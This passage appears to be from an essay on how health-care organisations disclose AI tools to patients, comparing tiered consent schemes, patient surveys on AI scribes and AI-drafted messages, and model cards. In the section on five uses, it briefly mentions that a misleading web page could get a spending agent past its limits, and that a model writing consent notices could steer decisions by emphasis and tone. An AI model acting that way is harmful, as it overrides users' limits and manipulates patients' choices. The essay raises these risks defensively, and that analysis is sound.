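Ursin and colleagues think doctors always owe patients an answer to the first of the four questions. How much more a doctor should explain depends on what the patient wants to know, how invasive and irreversible the treatment is, and how much it could reduce the patient's quality of life. If a system's diagnosis of lung cancer could lead to surgery or chemotherapy, the doctor should be ready to answer all four. If a system only estimates someone's age from an x-ray, the first answer is enough. They accept a limit, because a very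 long explanation for one patient takes time from others.

The scheme combines layers with tiers, but its order suits language models poorly. Nobody can yet reliably answer the fourth question for a language model, so the patients with the most at stake would get the least dependable layer. The answer to the third question is often more useful. From it, a Black woman could learn that developers had trained a system only on data from white men, which could matter a great deal to her. If the system is a language model, she should learn this before getting an explanation of why it produced a particular sentence.

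Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, turn the idea into a script that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The doctor first says, in one sentence, that an AI system will help and that a human remains responsible. A 30-second label then covers the system's purpose, its main limits and any groups for whom it may work less well, such as people over 75. A link or QR code leads to a full account for patients who want one. The doctor then uses teach-back to check that the patient knows what the AI adds and where it may fail, and offers a human-only review without penalty.

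The researchers have not tested the script on patients. They propose that clinics aim for at least 80% of patients to understand the explanation and for a median trust rating of at least 4 out of 5. The target for understanding is sensible, but the one for trust could do harm, because an honest label on a mediocre system ought to lower trust in it. A clinic that had to meet that target would have a reason to soften the label.

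Short labels can also leave out too much. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a label designed for people without technical training, with plain wording and a bar showing how risky the system is. One developer who commented on the design wanted a star rating. Stars are quick to read, but a system rated four stars overall might deserve only two for patients over 75.

The more basic difficulty is choosing which facts go in the top layer. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients with experience of AI scribes at an academic medical centre in New York. After a brief description, 84 agreed to the scribe's use, but only 57 did when the description added details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

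The study was not designed to establish causes, but the difference of 27 people, or about a quarter of the patients, suggests that the extra details mattered to patients' decisions. If a clinic put those details behind a link, which many people would not open, some patients would agree to something they would have refused had they read the details. This would benefit a clinic that wants to use its scribe as often as possible.

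Organisations should therefore sort facts by how likely they are to change a decision, not by how technical they are. The fact that a private company will store the recording for a year belongs in the first layer. An explanation of how the scribe separates two voices can go in the last layer, unless the method often fails.

### Whether telling people nothing is ever acceptable

The schemes differ most clearly on low-risk tools that patients can do little about. Mello and colleagues would let staff use them without telling patients, but Ursin and colleagues would require disclosure because they think doctors deceive patients by presenting a decision as purely human when AI contributed to it.

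Stein and colleagues also want at least a general notice, because some patients value knowing even when they can't refuse. They reject the comparison between using AI and consulting a colleague, which doctors don't normally mention to patients. They say AI tools are harder to explain than a colleague's advice, have inconsistent evidence of benefit, usually prompt the doctor to act, and nearly always appear without the doctor asking.

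People who work in health care are divided too. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 19 people connected with a large medical complex in Texas. Patient advocates and ethicists generally wanted patients to be notified. Doctors worried about overwhelming patients and about spending most of an appointment explaining software. One participant asked whether a surgeon should also need permission for each type of suture. Some participants favoured notice without a right to opt out, partly because doctors can't switch off some of the models built into their systems.

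In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a study from Northern Ireland, some interviewees suggested that patients may not need to be told about an AI tool once it has passed its initial tests. Ulizio and colleagues report that Texas now requires health workers to disclose AI used for diagnosis. But the law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that American rules on informed consent don't necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

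The disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks. The lowest tier in the scheme by Stein and colleagues can be a notice on a website, and Mello and colleagues also want organisations to be open about AI in general. A patient who never visits the website would hear nothing under either scheme.

The content of the public notice matters more than whether it is called disclosure. A patient learns almost nothing from a statement such as "We use AI to improve care". A list of each tool, its purpose and the date of its last test would let patients, journalists and regulators look up a particular one. If an organisation publishes such a list and its staff answer questions honestly, it seems acceptable for them not to mention a low-risk tool at the bedside. Without the list, nobody outside the organisation can check that the tool is low-risk.

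### Who decides that a tool is low-risk

*Consent All the Way Down* argues that the scheme by Mello and colleagues relies on abilities that people and hospitals often lack. The scheme treats a tool as safer if a human checks its output, but Mello and colleagues acknowledge that busy staff may defer to the tool. If a tool makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, 4 reach patients when staff catch 90% of them, but 20 do when staff catch half, and a tool that seemed to need no notice may then need one.

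According to the commentary, the scheme also treats patients inconsistently. Mello and colleagues worry that patients can't absorb more information, yet they expect the woman with the AI-written nursing summary to find its mistakes. To do that, she would need access to the record, enough time and some idea of what the summary should contain. Knowing that AI wrote the summary helps her somewhat, but less than the scheme implies.

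Hospitals may not be able to judge the risks either. The commentary cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident they could identify emerging AI risks. Little more than half had a formal process for approving AI before use. An organisation that can't measure a tool's risk has a reason to classify the risk as low, because the lowest category requires no action.

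According to the commentary, disclosing AI use to hospital patients could create the same problems as privacy policies. Researchers calculated in 2008 that the average American would need about 30 working days a year to read the privacy policies they encountered. Few people could judge what the policies said, and they could rarely negotiate the terms. If a hospital admission involved 30 AI tools and each came with the script by Li and colleagues, the patient would spend 30 to 45 minutes listening to scripts. The commentary proposes that competent intermediaries evaluate AI on patients' behalf, though by its own account they don't yet exist in health care.

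Mello and colleagues make a strong reply that disclosure also has drawbacks. They accept that some patients will refuse a tool that would have helped them. They also cite evidence that patients rate AI-drafted messages lower once they know AI drafted them.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues measured this effect in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). They sent invented exchanges between patients and doctors to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 people responded. The exchanges concerned a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the replies, with minimal changes by doctors, and people wrote the others. The researchers labelled replies as AI-written, as human-written or not at all, regardless of who had written them.

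Respondents rated their satisfaction with the AI's replies 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale than with the human ones. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 compared with a human label. The label's effect did not differ significantly between AI and human replies, so a reply drafted by AI and labelled as such should still score about 0.2 points above an unlabelled reply from a person. Disclosure therefore lowered satisfaction only slightly in this study, and Cavalier and colleagues conclude that this reduction has to be weighed against patients' right to relevant information. The study didn't test whether patients followed advice less often when it was labelled as AI, which would be a more serious problem.

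The respondents also ranked five ways of disclosing the use of AI. The most popular, which 33% put first, credited the doctor "with the support of automated tools". That wording doesn't mention AI, so the notice that patients find most comfortable may not be the most informative.

*Consent All the Way Down* replies that evidence about messages can't justify silence about a whole category of tools. That is right, but it supports changing the default more than abandoning tiers. An intermediary would also need some way to decide which tools deserve a patient's attention. Hospitals could start by notifying patients about every tool, and move one to the silent tier only after measuring how often it fails and how often staff catch its mistakes. A hospital that had done no testing would then have more to disclose, so it would have no incentive to leave tools untested. As Spector-Bagdady and London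 argue, the notice would not excuse the lack of testing.

### Five uses of a language model

A hospital can assign each tool to a tier before anyone uses it. A general assistant's tier has to depend on the request, because the same person may ask it to correct a letter and then ask whether two drugs are safe together. The table applies both designs to five uses.

| Use | What the user is told first | What choice they have | Who keeps the duty to test |
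|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | That the tool uses AI, once, with each change marked | Accept or undo each change, or turn the tool off | Developer |
| Asking about ibuprofen and a blood thinner | The specific danger, and to ask a pharmacist before taking anything | Use a named alternative, such as a pharmacist or the official leaflet | Developer, and any pharmacy that offers the assistant |
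| AI scribe at a doctor's appointment | That it records, who gets the recording and for how long | Decline, pause or withdraw, with no loss of care | Hospital for the notes, supplier for data security |
| Therapy chatbot | That it is not a person, what evidence supports it, who can read the conversations and what happens in a crisis | Consent or refuse after a discussion, with human help available | Clinic and developer, before patients use it |
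| Agent that spends money | Which accounts it can use, its limits and any commission | Set a spending cap, approve large purchases, revoke access | Developer, and the company that offers the agent |

Grammar correction needs the least disclosure. Marking the changes is more useful than describing the model, because the writer can see if "do not exceed two tablets" has lost its "not". The recipient usually needs no notice, since the writer has approved the text. The developer still has to test whether corrections change the meaning, because most people will accept them without much thought.

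A specific warning is enough for the question about ibuprofen because an answer, unlike an operation, changes nothing until the user acts on it. Applied mechanically, the scheme by Mello and colleagues would require the assistant to get formal consent before answering, since the possible physical harm is serious and the user can easily act on a notice. Below the warning and its reasons, the assistant could offer its record on questions about drug interactions, and then the developer's full test results.

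The assistant first has to recognise that the question is risky. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions concern drug interactions, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will add a warning to 27 of the drug-interaction questions and to about 19 questions that don't need one. Three people who ask about drug interactions will get no warning. A company can reduce that number by flagging more questions, but users will then see more warnings they don't need. The company therefore has to test the detector as well as the answers.

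An AI scribe poses more danger to patients' privacy than to their bodies. Stein and colleagues count privacy as a risk, but the first factor in the scheme by Mello and colleagues does not include it. Of the 103 patients in New York, 61 did not want the supplier to have their data, and 53 said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing illegal activity. Patients should therefore be able to have the recording paused without leaving the room.

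Timing also matters, because patients may find it hard to refuse a doctor face to face. Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit and asking again just before it starts. But according to *For the record*, a review of such tools, only 66% of general practitioners in one study had read the terms and conditions, and only 59% routinely asked for consent.

The patients in New York mostly held doctors responsible for medical errors linked to the scribe. Sixty-six named the doctor, 25 the supplier and 11 the hospital. Doctors can reasonably be expected to read the notes before signing them, but they can't test the software. One doctor in the study did not use the scribe because they didn't know whether it would understand a patient with a strong accent. The decision was sensible, but the hospital should have found this out beforehand.

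Stein and colleagues consider a therapy chatbot safer when a psychotherapist oversees it. Someone who confides in a general assistant at home has no therapist watching and may not think of the conversation as therapy. Fox News reports that Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose clearly that they are AI. This is a useful minimum, but users wouldn't learn from it whether the chatbot helps people with depression or what it does if someone mentions suicide.

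Consent to a therapy chatbot should be revisited as the software changes. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends a new discussion when an update changes a tool's risks or abilities. An update could make a chatbot more likely to agree with whatever a patient says, and the patient's earlier consent would not cover that change.

An agent differs from the other four because it can do harm before the user has read anything. Someone asked to approve forty purchases a week will probably start approving them without looking, so spending limits work better than requiring approval for every purchase. If the agent needs approval for any purchase over $50 and can spend no more than $200 a month without it, the user can lose at most $200 a month on unapproved purchases, even if they ignore every notice. The limits must not depend on the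 model's judgement, and the company has to test whether a misleading web page can cause the agent to bypass them.

In all five cases, an organisation remains responsible for testing. A user can fairly accept a particular risk that they understand and can avoid, but users are not responsible for finding faults in the model at any tier. The higher tiers need more testing as well as more disclosure.

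The model should not write its own notices for the higher tiers. *Accountability for large language models in health care* warns that when a language model arranges the information for a patient's consent, the order and emphasis it chooses can influence the decision, and its confident tone can make this influence hard to notice. A fixed text that people have checked is safer for the first layer, and the model can then help answer questions about it.

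### System cards and who reads them

The deepest layer for most language models is the system card, a document in which the developer describes the system, its tests and its known risks. It grew out of the model card, which *Knowledge Cards* (2026) traces to a 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted developers to state a model's intended use, its limits and how well it works for different groups. A system card also covers what surrounds the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains that companies which build or buy products containing a model can't judge the risk from the model alone. An assistant that can search a pharmacy's records poses different risks from the same model in a plain chat window.

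Developers don't always provide even basic information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined the model cards of 18 popular models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A keyword search found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in only 12 of them, though the sample was small and the search may have missed some wording.

The American government has proposed dropping one such requirement. Under what officials call the "model card" requirement, developers of certified health software must currently supply detailed information about predictive tools, including AI. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a plan to revise the rule, and *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the health department's technology office (ASTP/ONC), states that the change would remove the requirement entirely. Reed Smith's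 *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that one of the office's reasons is a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

That objection matters, since a document that nobody uses costs money and protects no one. But a doctor with ten minutes per patient was never likely to read the cards. The better test is whether hospitals choose safer tools, or set them up more safely, when their technical staff have the cards. Evidence of this would make the case for the requirement much stronger.

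Ordinary users will rarely open a system card, and most have no reason to. Its main readers are auditors, researchers, journalists and companies that build on the model. Even they may struggle to find what they need because model cards, as *Knowledge Cards* notes, describe limitations in general prose about the whole system. A statement that the model "may give inaccurate medical information" wouldn't help a pharmacy chain decide which questions to block.

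A deep layer therefore protects users only if someone reads it and moves the important facts to a layer that users see. For instance, if a pharmacy learned from the card that the model struggles with brand names, it could have its assistant ask for the active ingredient on the first screen. The person with the headache would benefit without knowing the card existed.
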